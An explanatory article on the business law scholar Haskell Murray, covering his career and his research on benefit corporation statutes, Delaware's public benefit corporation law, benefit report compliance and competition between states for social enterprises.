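# Haskell Murray: business law professor and scholar of benefit corporations

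## Who is Haskell Murray, and what does he study?

Haskell Murray is an American legal scholar who teaches business law and business ethics at Belmont University in Nashville, Tennessee. Most of his research concerns social enterprises, organisations that use commercial activity to pursue a social purpose. His best-known articles are about the benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must by law consider a public benefit and other people's interests as well as shareholders' returns. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010, and Murray was publishing on the new laws by 2012. He had practised corporate law before studying them, and he writes at length about what a given statute would require of a director.

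### Education and legal practice

Murray earned a bachelor's degree in business administration at Rhodes College and a law degree at Georgia State University. His Belmont University faculty profile, *Haskell Murray*, also lists a clerkship at the Delaware Court of Chancery in Wilmington and work as a corporate attorney at two global firms, King & Spalding in Atlanta and Weil, Gotshal & Manges in New York. He holds certificates in two subjects close to what he went on to teach, international commercial arbitration from Johannes Kepler University in Austria and negotiation from Harvard Law School's Negotiation Institute.

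Many American companies incorporate in Delaware even if they do business elsewhere. The state's Court of Chancery decides, without a jury, what their directors owe to shareholders, so its rulings set rules for companies across the country. For example, Business Law Today's *Trulia and the Demise of “Disclosure Only” Settlements in Delaware* explains that in 2016 the court announced it would stop approving settlements that gave shareholders only extra disclosure, unless the settlements met certain conditions.

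Companies have recently begun to question Delaware's lead as a place to incorporate. In *Delaware’s Status as the Favored Corporate Home*, Simmerman, Chandler and Berger (2024) reported that many clients of their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, were asking whether to remain there.

### Teaching at Belmont

Murray was an academic before he moved to Belmont University in Nashville. In an article connected with an October 2012 symposium on social enterprise at Regent University School of Law, the law professor Johnson thanked "Professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Haskell Murray" for their comments. Murray joined Belmont's Jack C. Massey College of Business in 2013, according to the university's *Murray’s Article Accepted by Prestigious American Business Law Journal*. He signed his articles as Assistant Professor of Management in 2014 and as Assistant Professor of Management and Business Law in 2016.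 Belmont later made him Professor of Management and Business Law, and he is now Professor of Business Law and Business Ethics.

He teaches undergraduate and graduate courses in business law, business ethics, negotiation and alternative dispute resolution (settling a conflict without a trial, such as by arbitration). Belmont's Kayleigh Reindl interviewed him in October 2025 about how he runs his law classes. *Where Business Law Meets Virtue* (Reindl, 2025) reports that he keeps returning to the principles behind the rules. He asks students why a society has laws and why it needs checks and balances, and steers them towards people's tendency to give in to selfish impulses and the dangers of absolute authority. He told Reindl that "if you dig deep enough into any subject," you find the fundamental questions about human nature, justice and virtue.

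In the rest of the interview, Murray discusses how a teacher should behave. He had been reading Stanley Hauerwas's *The Character of Virtue*, a book of letters to a godson, in a faculty group, and he admired Hauerwas for admitting to impatience while recommending patience. He thinks the biggest pitfall for professors who talk about character is appearing to have all the answers. When a student misses class or struggles in an exam, he now tries to react with curiosity instead of frustration, because such students usually face more difficulties than a teacher would imagine. One of his models is Marjorie Knowles, a law school professor of his who, he recalled, might have talked less than anyone else in the room. The interview is a university feature, so it shows Murray's aims but not how his classes go.

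Murray has taught business ethics at the Turney Center Industrial Complex, a men's prison in Only, Tennessee, about 75 minutes from campus. Belmont offers a business degree there with the Tennessee Higher Education Initiative, a nonprofit. Murray was already involved in prison ministry at Turney when he agreed to teach in the programme, in the spring of 2023. Most of the courses run online, but he drove out to teach in person, which he told Belmont's Jasmine Simmons was "an important part of equity" in the students' education. Simmons (2023), in *Continuing the Transformative Work of Education in Prisons*, reports Murray's count that fifteen students made well over 1,000 contributions to the course discussion board in one semester. Their computer lab opened on weekdays from roughly three to five in the afternoon, and a firewall kept them off the open internet. Murray attributed the participation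 partly to everyone having met face to face. Charlton (2026), in *Five Years In, A Prison Education Program is Rewriting the Odds*, reported the programme's second graduation ceremony at the prison.

In 2016, Murray won the Master Teacher Competition of the Midwest Academy of Legal Studies in Business and a best paper award from the *Journal of Legal Studies in Business*. The academy's southeastern counterpart named him Junior Professor of the Year that same year, and he served as its president in 2018–19. Belmont University's business school named him its Scholar of the Year for 2016–17. The university also lists several Players' Choice Awards from the basketball, baseball and women's soccer teams.

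### Blogging

Murray co-edits the Business Law Prof Blog, part of a network of blogs by law professors. Dale Oesterle of Ohio State University ran the blog when it launched, according to TaxProf Blog. Murray was already a co-editor when he was an assistant professor, according to a Belmont University notice about a campus talk.

He also wrote for other blogs. On July 23, 2013, on Law & Social Entrepreneurship, he asked how many benefit corporations people had formed. The available data suggested fewer than 300 in the first three years of the statutes. Delaware was about to introduce its own version, which B Lab, the nonprofit that campaigns for these laws, was calling a "seismic shift in corporate law". Murray (2014), in *Social Enterprise Innovation*, compared his count with that claim and concluded that it was "a bit soon" to speak of such a shift. The article also reworks ideas he first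 posted on The Conglomerate, another law blog, so his posts can serve as early drafts of his scholarship.

Two years later, Murray (2016) reported a larger number in *The Social Enterprise Law Market* but had much the same doubt. He put the total at about 1,000 benefit corporations across many states in the statutes' first four years. By comparison, Delaware alone gained more than 169,000 new business entities of all kinds in 2014.

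The Business Law Prof Blog remains active. Between November 1 and November 23, 2026, seven of its posts appeared in the list of business law news that the CLS Blue Sky Blog publishes each working day, including posts on companies leaving Delaware and the first decisions of Nevada's business court. The list gives headlines without bylines, so it doesn't show whether Murray still writes for the Business Law Prof Blog.

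### Publications

Most of Murray's articles are about social enterprise, and they follow the legislation as it spread. He wrote the earliest, on the low-profit limited liability company (L3C), with Edward Hwang in 2011. Vermont introduced the L3C in 2008 through the country's first social enterprise statute, whose drafters hoped the form would draw investment from charitable foundations. Eight more states passed similar statutes, but the form did not catch on. North Carolina repealed its statute from January 2014, and Murray reported in 2016 that only about 1,200 L3Cs existed, most of them small.

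By then he had turned to benefit corporations. *Choose Your Own Master* (2012) surveys the early statutes and distinguishes them from private certification; Johnson cited it as a good summary of the laws. *Defending Patagonia* (2013) covers mergers and acquisitions. *Social Enterprise Innovation* compares Delaware's law with the template that most other states followed, and *The Social Enterprise Law Market* examines whether states compete to attract these companies. That article grew out of a handbook chapter, *State Laboratories and Social Enterprise Law*. A later piece, *Adopting Stakeholder Advisory Boards*, proposes a formal role for stakeholders, the people affected by a company's conduct, whether or not they own shares. He also gave a talk in Cincinnati on how the various social enterprise forms compete, which Belmont University reported in *Murray Speaks at Corporate Law Center Symposium*.

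Murray kept a chart comparing benefit corporation statutes state by state, and for the 2016 article he collected data on the new companies by hand. In August 2013 he telephoned people who had worked on Delaware's law, including Frederick Alexander and Erik Trojian. Alexander, a Delaware corporate lawyer on the bar association committee that dealt with the law, said he had started out quite sceptical but had come to think it might be of some use. Trojian, B Lab's director of policy, said that most objections came from state bar associations and that business people took to the idea more eagerly than lawyers did.

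Belmont University reports that at least five states used his earlier work in drafting their social enterprise statutes. The university does not name the states, so the claim is hard to check, though legislative drafters would want something like a state-by-state chart.

The *Harvard Business Law Review*, which published *Social Enterprise Innovation*, accepted under 5 percent of submissions, according to Belmont University's *Murray Authors, Presents Research Article*. The *American Business Law Journal*, which published the advisory boards article, accepted about 3 percent.

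Outside social enterprise, he has written on the duties of directors in subsidiaries, where a parent company may hold all the shares. His research interests also include sports law. He published a case study for teachers about Ben & Jerry's and its struggles with social responsibility abroad. Belmont University's *Murray Authors Publications, Speaks at Southeastern Association of Law School Conference* announced the case study along with a paper on how interest groups shape corporate legislation.

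Murray has also been working on a casebook, *The Law of Social Enterprise*, with the law professors Cass Brewer, Dana Brakman Reiser and Alicia Plerhoples. Brakman Reiser's Brooklyn Law School curriculum vitae, from about 2023, listed the book as in progress and under contract with Carolina Academic Press.

### What a benefit corporation is

"Social enterprise" has no settled definition. Some writers use the term only for businesses whose products directly help disadvantaged people, such as affordable clean water. That excludes Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's, whose customers are mostly better off. Others apply it to any entity that uses business methods and has a significant social purpose. In 2014, Murray defined a social enterprise as an entity that earns revenue through commercial activity "with the common good as its primary purpose". He conceded that "primary" sets a stricter standard than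 the statutes, which require directors to consider several interests but don't rank them. But without that word, he thought, it would be nearly impossible to tell a social enterprise from an ordinary company with a generous corporate social responsibility programme.

The benefit corporation is the most widely adopted legal form for such businesses. Most early statutes followed model legislation that the Philadelphia lawyer Bill Clark drafted and B Lab promoted. Clark's firm, Faegre Drinker, said in *Bill Clark and Lizzie Babson Article Published in William Mitchell Law Review* (2012) that he had drafted every benefit corporation bill enacted or introduced by then.

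Under the template, a company must pursue a general public benefit, which means a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Shareholders can vote the company into or out of benefit corporation status by a two-thirds majority. When making decisions, directors must consider shareholders, employees (including those of subsidiaries and suppliers), customers, the community, the environment, the company's short- and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public benefit. Each year the company publishes a benefit report that describes how it has pursued that benefit and measures its performance against an independent standard. If the company fails to pursue the benefit, a director or shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the stock can bring a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. Customers and neighbours can't bring one unless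 the company's charter or bylaws allow it.

Delaware wrote its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC). B Lab worked on it for eighteen months with Delaware institutions, including the state bar's corporation law council and the Court of Chancery, where Murray had clerked. The governor signed the law on July 17, 2013, and it took effect on August 1. In Murray's view, Delaware "merely consulted" the model legislation. The state did not require a public annual report or an outside standard, and people at B Lab told Murray they would have liked both.

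A benefit corporation differs from an ordinary corporation mainly in what its directors must consider. On the traditional view, as summarised by Marquette University Law School, a for-profit corporation's only legitimate purpose is to maximise value for its shareholders. Its directors can treat workers or neighbours well if that eventually benefits shareholders. Directors of a benefit corporation must consider those people whether or not it benefits shareholders. A benefit corporation is still a business with shareholders and can pay them dividends, which a nonprofit cannot do, and its status does not exempt it from income tax.

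People most often confuse benefit corporations with Certified B Corps, partly because B Lab backs both. A Certified B Corp is a company that has passed B Lab's private assessment. B Lab certified the first ones in June 2007, almost three years before any state had a benefit corporation statute, and it certifies partnerships, limited liability companies, sole proprietors and foreign firms as well as corporations. A company can therefore have either status without the other, since none of the benefit corporation statutes in force when Murray compared them in 2014 required certification.

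B Lab already had a certificate, but a private certificate does not change directors' legal duties. B Lab wanted a new legal form because, as Kimbrell recounts, it had come to think existing corporate law was inadequate for social enterprises. Its co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert said in a 2010 talk that Murray quotes, "Right now our capitalist system is not serving society; it's serving shareholders." Clark and Larry Vranka gave more specific aims in a white paper. They wanted to meet a demand from social entrepreneurs, give the corporation a purpose that takes society into account, and make companies with such a purpose more transparent and accountable.

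All this depends on the claim that ordinary company law obliges directors to put shareholders first. The law professor Mohsen Manesh, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2018, called the claim an "assertion" on which the statutes largely rest. Thomas Lee Hazen wrote on the same blog in 2020 that scholars had argued over the purpose of the corporation for nearly ninety years and seemed to have settled on a middle ground. Despite the debate, more than 30 states had benefit corporation statutes by 2018, and the form is now available in the "overwhelming majority" of US jurisdictions, according to Klavens Law Group's *Benefit Corporations*.

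## What did Murray think was wrong with benefit corporation law?

Murray's main objections were that benefit corporation statutes gave directors no guidance on what to do when shareholders' interests and the public benefit conflict, and that they let hardly anyone hold a company to its promises. He raised both in *Improving Benefit Corporation Law*, a 2013 essay for the CLS Blue Sky Blog written shortly before Delaware's law took effect. He developed them a year later in *Social Enterprise Innovation*, where he judged Delaware's law better than the model legislation in most respects.

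### How Delaware's law differed from the model

The table shows the main differences as Murray found them in 2014.

| | Model legislation | Delaware's 2013 law |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | General benefit to society and the environment; specific benefits optional | At least one specific benefit, named in the charter |
| Directors' duty | Consider seven listed groups of interests | Balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and the specific benefit |
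| Outside standard | Compulsory | Optional |
| Benefit report | Every year, open to the public | Every two years, to shareholders |
| Who may sue | The company, its directors, owners of 2 percent of its shares or 5 percent of its parent, and anyone the charter or bylaws name | Owners of 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million in stock if that is less |
| Directors' liability | No damages for failing to pursue the benefit, unless the company's own rules allow them | No breach of duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment |

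Delaware left more to each company, letting a PBC decide whether to require annual public reports or an outside standard in its charter or bylaws. Murray mostly approved, because reporting might cost a small business more than it is worth. He also doubted that a compulsory standard achieves much, since the available standards vary widely and an opportunistic company could pick the weakest.

Murray took a middle position on the choice between general and specific benefits. B Lab insisted on a general benefit. Its co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert argued that selling fair trade coffee doesn't help anybody much if the seller is also dumping effluent or treating its workers poorly. Bill Callison, a lawyer involved with Colorado's statute, objected to the "mighty load" this puts on a company with a narrower mission, whose directors would have to think about numerous groups in every decision. Murray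 saw some value in a general duty as a reminder not to harm people unnecessarily, but he found the term too vague to guide a director and welcomed Delaware's requirement of a specific benefit.

Companies could get around that demand. One lawyer told Murray about using the model's general wording as a company's "specific" benefit and leaving the details to the bylaws. The Delaware Secretary of State was allowing it.

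### Which interest comes first?

The model legislation lists seven groups of interests, or thirteen if one separates, for example, a company's own employees from those of its suppliers, and the local environment from the global one. Delaware's statute lists three. Neither ranks the interests. Delaware's also requires directors to "balance" the interests rather than "consider" them.

Murray asked three lawyers who had worked on these statutes whether the change from "consider" to "balance" mattered. Frederick Alexander thought people had exaggerated its importance, since directors who balance interests can still give one of them negligible weight. Samuel Nolen, who served with Alexander on the Delaware bar's committee, thought "balance" set a higher standard. Callison thought "consider" was the more active word and "balance" the vaguer one. Murray himself thought that directors who must "consider"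 an interest can think about it and then disregard it, while directors who must "balance" it probably have to give it some weight.

The same decision may often serve all three interests, and then the wording makes no difference. Murray was concerned with what he called "zero sum situations", in which serving one interest means sacrificing another. He proposed that the statute make the specific public benefit the company's top priority. Directors would still consider shareholders and other affected people, but they would know which interest prevails.

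The idea goes back to *Choose Your Own Master* (2012), which argued for a well-defined statement of purpose both in the statutes and in each company's founding documents. Murray expected such priorities to work mainly by signalling a company's purpose and guiding its directors, and did not expect courts to enforce them often. In support, he later cited William Allen, a former head of the Court of Chancery, who had written that unenforceable standards have some value because most people like to think of themselves as living up to society's expectations. On this view, a priority rule helps directors who want to do the right thing but are unsure what it is, though it does little to restrain those who don't care.

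Murray thought courts might put a PBC's named benefit ahead of the interests of the broad class of people the company affects, because judges often let a specific term in a statute control a general one. That would leave the harder conflict, between the benefit and the shareholders, unresolved. He thought the benefit should logically win because the form is called a public benefit corporation. The name is weak support, though, when the statute lists shareholders' interests first and sets no ranking. New York's statute does give priority to general public benefit. Murray called this helpful but pointed out that the concept is loose enough to include benefits to shareholders.

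### Who can hold the company to its promise?

Under the model legislation, workers, customers and neighbours usually have to rely on shareholders or directors to start a benefit enforcement proceeding. Murray compared giving shareholders that job to "asking the fox to guard the henhouse". Even a public-spirited shareholder has little reason to sue, because a win brings no damages and lawyers have little incentive to take the case. He suspected that the drafters had deliberately made the proceeding weak because they feared frivolous suits. By 2014 he had found no reported litigation involving any benefit corporation, though he attributed this to the companies being new, mostly small and mostly held by a few owners.

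Delaware's law has the same weakness. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, and the statute treats directors as having met their duties if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a sensible person could approve it.

The model legislation also sets no penalty for publishing a false benefit report or failing to publish one, and the report is largely a narrative that the company writes about itself. New Jersey revoked the benefit corporation status of any company that filed no report for two years in a row. Murray pointed out that directors could then stop filing to abandon the form without the shareholder vote that leaving normally requires.

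Murray's main proposals were a minimum level of charitable giving and a partial asset lock, a rule that reserves some of a company's assets for its social purpose so that the owners cannot take everything out. Both are measurable, and a court can check whether a company gave away a set share of its revenue far more easily than whether it had a "material positive impact on society". Murray would have let companies meet the giving minimum in money or in employees' time. He wanted the minimum to be reasonably low but higher than what an average profit-focused company gives. He wrote that if it drove some social enterprises out of business, perhaps those companies should not have existed anyway.

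He also suggested that every report contain a few standard figures, such as the percentage of employees who earn a living wage, and that very small companies might be exempt. People affected by a company could have a quick way to take it to court over a missing report.

Murray warned in the 2013 essay that too much accountability "could suffocate growth," while too little could make the benefit corporation form meaningless to investors, governments and customers.

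### An illustration: two offers for one company

A sale tests both complaints, because it may be the directors' last decision about the mission. Murray wrote about such sales in *Defending Patagonia* (2013). When the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation sells control of it, a 1986 case, *Revlon*, requires the directors to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Under another case, *Unocal*, courts look harder than usual at steps a board takes to fend off a buyer.

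In 2014, Murray was still unsure whether either case would apply to a PBC. If neither did, he saw a danger. The threat of a takeover can discipline the directors of an ordinary company, but PBC directors seemed free to accept any reasonable bid and justify it as a balancing of interests. He proposed the asset lock and the giving minimum partly to stop them from "selling out" in this way.

Suppose a company receives two cash offers, one for $100 million from a buyer who would end the company's mission and one for $80 million from a buyer who would keep it. Both buyers have the money, and the directors have no personal stake in either bid.

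- **Ordinary Delaware corporation:** the directors must take the $100 million, since *Revlon* makes price decisive.
- **Model legislation:** the directors must consider the shareholders, the workers, the community and the mission. They may then choose either offer.
- **Delaware PBC:** the directors must balance the extra $20 million against the mission and the people the sale would affect. They can defend either choice if they inform themselves properly.
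- **Murray's priority rule:** the directors should take the $80 million, because the higher bid would end the benefit that comes first.

His rule gives the clearest answer of the three benefit corporation rules, but taken literally, it would also favour a $30 million bid from a buyer who would keep the company's mission. A legislature that adopted the rule would probably need to limit how much shareholders can be made to give up.

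An asset lock would change shareholders' incentives rather than directors' instructions. If it reserved 25 percent of the sale price for charity whenever a buyer ended the mission, shareholders would receive $75 million from the higher bid and $80 million from the lower one. Even shareholders who cared only about money would then prefer the buyer who kept the mission. In this example, any lock above 20 percent would have that effect.

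The Court of Chancery answered part of Murray's question on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025, MPower was about to breach a debt condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85 percent of the company.

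A committee of three independent directors looked for alternatives and then approved the deal. Owners of more than half the stock had demanded a vote, and the company's lawyers and chief executive had recommended one, but the board never held one. Shareholders with about 30 percent of the stock sued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

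They lost. Vice Chancellor Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to put price above everything else in a sale of control, because the statute requires them to balance it against other interests. He also held that the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions defeated the claims against the committee. The claims that the lenders had assisted a breach failed too, because the directors had not breached any duty.

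So the directors in the illustration could accept either $80 million or $100 million without breaching *Revlon*. In MPower's case, the balancing duty protected directors from shareholders who complained about money, and the complaint did not address what the committee knew about the mission or the people the deal affected. This fits Murray's 2014 prediction that PBC directors would have significantly more protection than ordinary directors.

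The ruling is limited because the shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and had not used their right to inspect company records before suing. The court also did not decide whether judges should ask if a PBC board's balancing was reasonable, a test it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". As Gibson Dunn pointed out, a better-prepared complaint could be much harder to dismiss.

### Do companies need these laws at all?

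Some scholars think the laws Murray was trying to repair were unnecessary. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, argues that ordinary corporate law already lets directors act for the public good. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who act in good faith, and directors can nearly always believe that a good deed will bring the company goodwill. Joo's best example is Occidental Petroleum, whose board approved spending $50 million on a museum for its chief executive's private art collection and pledged another $35 million to run it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1991 without requiring proof that shareholders would benefit.

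The usual counterexample is Craigslist, the classified advertising site. Its founders lost a 2010 case against eBay, a minority shareholder, after they openly put public service ahead of making money. Joo reads the case narrowly because it concerned a takeover defence, which courts examine more strictly than everyday decisions. Joo thinks directors are unlikely to be liable for favouring the public unless they admit to doing so.

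Yosifon (2026) instead describes the same law as giving directors complete discretion over how to pursue profit but none over whether profit is the goal. In practice the two accounts may lead to similar decisions, but the difference matters to a director who wants to be candid. Under Joo's account, an ordinary company can often favour its workers or the environment so long as its directors say that shareholders will gain too, a pretext that a PBC's directors don't need.

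Joo's argument is also weakest in the two-offer illustration. *Revlon* applies to ordinary companies when the board sells control, so the directors could not turn down $20 million on a vague hope of goodwill. Joo is more persuasive about everyday decisions about wages or donations.

Joo largely agrees with Murray on accountability, but his example raises a problem for Murray's remedy. Patagonia, a California benefit corporation, lists a "just, equitable and supportive working environment" among its specific benefits. In June 2024 it gave ninety customer service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and resigning with severance pay. The workers had no standing to sue, and Joo thinks the wording is too vague for even a shareholder to prove a violation. Ranking that benefit first would have given Patagonia's directors little guidance. The company's pledge to give 1 percent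 of its revenue to environmental groups is far easier to check and resembles Murray's giving minimum, but Patagonia adopted it in 1985, long before benefit corporations existed.

A fixed priority might also deter investors. Someone who owned a tenth of the company in the illustration would receive $8 million instead of $10 million, and would know before investing that the directors had to choose the lower bid. Murray had little evidence against this worry. When he wrote in 2014, few social enterprises had attracted outside capital, and he expected investors to demand assurances of adequate financial and social returns. Alexander took no position on whether many investors would be comfortable with the form.

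One reply is that investors can price a clear rule more easily than a balancing test whose result they can't predict. Delaware required a specific benefit partly to give investors notice of what they were buying. Since then, several very highly valued companies have become PBCs, as Gibson Dunn notes. Their success suggests that investors will accept balancing, though they might still refuse to have their interests ranked second.

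### What has Delaware changed since 2013?

Delaware has made it much easier to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and easier to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's 2013 law, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, required the owners of 90 percent of each class of stock to approve a conversion into a PBC, and two-thirds to approve leaving. Shareholders who did not support a conversion had appraisal rights, which let them ask the Court of Chancery to set the fair value of their shares. Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues (2014), in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*, pointed out that "fair value" could be ambiguous for a company with both public and private purposes.

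By 2019, the vote required to become a public benefit corporation had fallen to two-thirds, as Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) shows. The 2020 amendments lowered the vote required to become or stop being one to a majority of the outstanding shares and ended the special appraisal rights, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). JD Supra's *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law* suggests that those rights may have deterred some companies that feared having to pay objecting shareholders in cash.

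As of 2026, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires no special vote for conversion. Companies follow the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, which needs approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless the charter requires more. The state's latest amendments, in force since August 1, 2026, changed three sections elsewhere in its corporate law, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

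To sue, shareholders must still own at least 2 percent of the company's stock or, if the company is listed, at least $2 million worth if that is less. In a PBC worth $10 billion, that means $200 million of stock if the company is private but only $2 million if it is listed. The 2013 provision covered derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but the Delaware Code now applies the threshold to any suit over the balancing duty.

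Directors have gained protection as well. Many Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. In 2013, a PBC could choose to state in its charter that a disinterested director's failure to balance interests did not count as disloyalty or bad faith. This is now the default, and a company that wants stricter treatment must say so in its charter. Delaware has also dropped a rule that Murray had wanted other states to copy, which required every PBC to identify itself as one in its name.

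Most of these changes run against his call for more accountability. The Delaware Code still does not rank the three interests, and it has no asset lock or giving minimum. The statement on the public benefit is still due only every two years and only to shareholders. In the two-offer illustration, the lower vote means that the owners of just over half the voting shares could now, with the board's agreement, end the company's PBC status before selling it. Its directors would then be running an ordinary corporation, and under *Revlon* they would be expected to take the $100 million offer.

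## What did he find about reporting, competition between states and stakeholders' influence?

Murray looked for the benefit reports of 100 early benefit corporations and found eight. He concluded that the laws were not delivering the transparency their supporters had promised. In later work he asked why states had passed these laws and how stakeholders might gain more influence over the companies.

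### How many companies published a benefit report?

Murray based his earlier criticisms mostly on reading statutes and talking to the people who drafted them. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) checked what companies did. In July 2014 he took every benefit corporation dating from 2012 or earlier in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, four states with early statutes and freely available formation dates. That gave him 123 companies, 23 of which had dissolved, merged or become inactive.

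Of the 100 that remained, 76 had a website, and he went through every page of those sites. He tried to reach the other 24 by email or LinkedIn. He sent all his messages within a week, because social entrepreneurs tend to know one another and a company that heard about the study might have rushed to publish a report.

Five of California's 72 active companies had a report, as did three of New York's 16. None of the 12 in Hawaii and Virginia did. Murray had expected a rate of 30 to 60 percent, based on compliance rates for certain tax forms. Of the companies without a website, two admitted they had no report and 22 never answered. Leaving out those 22, some of which may have been dormant, raises the rate only to about 10 percent. Murray counted them because the statutes require a company without a website to give its report to anyone who asks.

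The eight reports ranged from two pages to fifty. Seven used B Lab's standard, and the eighth, from Nella Terra Cellars in California, named one person as its outside standard. Patagonia's 43-page report covered several subsidiaries, although Bill Clark, who drafted the model legislation, told Murray that each benefit corporation must produce its own report. Murray gave credit for anything that could reasonably pass as an answer to a statutory requirement. Even so, the longest report, from Scientific Certification Systems, did not meet California's requirement to identify the owners of 5 percent or more of the company.

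He offered three explanations for the low rate. First, the form was new, and even many lawyers didn't know its rules. Farm from a Box told him it had no report because it was still "in pilot mode without revenue yet", but the statutes make no exception for that. Second, most of the companies were very small. Third, none of the four states required companies to file the report with the government or set a specific penalty for not producing one.

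The study covered nearly all the oldest benefit corporations in those four states, so chance had little effect on the result there. The result is less reliable for other states and later years. Since all four states lacked filing rules and penalties, the study can't show whether such rules work, though Murray expected much better compliance in states like Minnesota, which has both. Some companies may have sent reports to their shareholders without posting them, and a company with no report may still have done plenty of good. Murray thought compliance was already rising by the time he published, partly because he had been telling people in the field about his results. In *Understanding and Improving Benefit Corporation Reporting* (2016), he repeated the figure for an audience of practising lawyers but did not update it.

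### What would make companies report?

Murray wanted states to require companies to file their reports and to punish those that didn't, first with fines and eventually with dissolution. He also liked Florida's rule, which lets a court award legal costs to shareholders who sue over a missing report. He suggested that workers and customers might get a right to sue, only over missing reports, if they first wrote to the board and waited a reasonable time. Anyone who brought a frivolous case could have to pay the other side's costs.

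In 2014 Murray suggested that every company report a few standard figures. A year later he doubted that any figure would suit every industry. He proposed that each company choose some measures and keep to them for perhaps five years, though he preferred that the organisation behind the company's outside standard choose them. He also pointed out that counting charitable donations might discourage companies whose products are themselves the social benefit. That is a fair objection to his own idea of a minimum level of giving, which he still favoured in 2016.

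He considered exempting companies with annual revenue below $1 million, or even $100,000, from reporting. This would limit the burden to companies that can bear it, but it would also raise the compliance rate simply by excusing many companies that don't comply.

His most encouraging example was the United Kingdom's regulator of community interest companies, a legal form comparable to the benefit corporation. The regulator worked part-time with a staff of six and a budget below £300,000. It oversaw more than 10,000 companies, nearly all of which filed their reports. The budget came to less than £30 per company, but an American state would have spread the cost over far fewer companies. California had 189 benefit corporations in late 2015, so the same budget would have come to almost £1,600 each.

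In *Rising to Their Full Potential*, Horton (2019) discussed social disclosure through the Securities and Exchange Commission as a federal alternative. That would spare the states the expense, but companies would still have to pay to comply.

### Do states compete for these companies?

Murray suspected that most states did not require filing because they had no money to spare for it. Campaigners had told legislatures that the laws would cost almost nothing.

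With ordinary corporations, part of the answer is fees. Delaware could charge a large company up to $180,000 a year in 2016. Scholars disagree about whether competition has led states to favour managers at shareholders' expense, a "race to the bottom", or to write laws that investors prefer. In *The Social Enterprise Law Market*, Murray asked whether states were competing for social enterprises in the same way. He compared the forms then on offer:

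| Form | Where available in 2016 | Social purpose | Standards and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-profit limited liability company (L3C) | Vermont and several other states | Charitable or educational aims come before income | None |
| Benefit corporation | Most states with a social enterprise law | General public benefit | Outside standard and yearly public report |
| Benefit limited liability company (LLC) | Maryland and Oregon | As for a benefit corporation | As for a benefit corporation |
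| Social purpose corporation | California and Washington | One or more specific purposes | No outside standard; yearly reports in California |
| PBC | Delaware, with versions in Colorado and Minnesota | Specific benefit plus a wider balancing duty | In Delaware, a report to shareholders every two years |

Murray wanted benefit corporations to rank their purposes clearly. The L3C has the clearest ranking of the legal forms, but its adoption stalled. This is only weak evidence against his priority rule, because the foundations meant to invest in L3Cs had another reason to hesitate. The Internal Revenue Service had not confirmed that a foundation could safely treat a stake in an L3C as a charitable investment.

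Connecticut introduced a way for shareholders to lock in a benefit corporation's mission by unanimous vote once the company is two years old. The company can then merge only with a benefit corporation that has a similar lock, and can sell its assets only to such a company or to a charity. In the two-offer illustration, the lock could rule out even the $80 million buyer who would keep the mission, if that buyer had no lock of its own. Murray thought this too strict because shareholders might do more good by selling to an ordinary company at a high price and giving the money away. He still preferred a partial asset lock.

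The evidence suggested that states had little fee revenue to compete for. Murray and three colleagues spent more than a year collecting numbers from state offices, where they often struggled to find anyone who knew what a benefit corporation was. By late 2015 they had counted 2,636 benefit corporations and 640 benefit LLCs. Even with about 1,270 L3Cs, the total was below 5,000, compared with almost six million corporations nationwide. Hardly any companies were organizing outside their home states either. Murray cited Eric Talley's finding that only 5 percent of the companies that adopted California's new forms in the first eight months had headquarters elsewhere.

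He therefore proposed that states were engaged in "jurisdictional positioning". They were passing laws early to be well placed if the business ever became valuable, since companies rarely move once they settle in a state and lawyers recommend the law they know.

His other explanation was lobbying. B Lab was organised and persistent, and although it is a nonprofit, it charged companies from $500 to more than $50,000 a year for certification. Managers liked laws that protected them from liability. Politicians could support a popular cause that appealed to both left and right and cost almost nothing. Lobbying seems the better explanation, because a state preparing to compete with other states would keep its statute up to date, and Murray observed that states showed little interest in amending these laws after passing them.

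He advised states that did want to compete to copy much of what Delaware had done by starting early, setting up a specialist business court, revising the law regularly and running a responsive filing office. New Jersey had only five benefit corporations, and he suspected this was partly because its officials were unfamiliar with this type of company. A large tax break might attract companies, but it would be expensive and would tempt businesses that only pretended to have a mission. He also advised states to seek law professors' support, because students tend to recommend the law they learned.

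Part of the argument is hard to reconcile with his complaints about vague statutes. If benefit corporations became common, courts would have to decide what phrases such as "material positive impact" mean, and a state with a clear lead could charge more for its courts' expertise. That state might then have little reason to make its law clearer.

### How have the numbers changed?

There are now far more benefit corporations, though nobody has a reliable national total. In *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, the Grunin Center at New York University's law school verified public data for 13 jurisdictions and counted close to 7,000. It found no full public list for Nevada or Delaware, the two leaders in 2015.

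| State | Late 2015 (Murray) | 2025–26 (Grunin Center) |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1,130 | No full public list |
| Delaware | 368 | No full public list |
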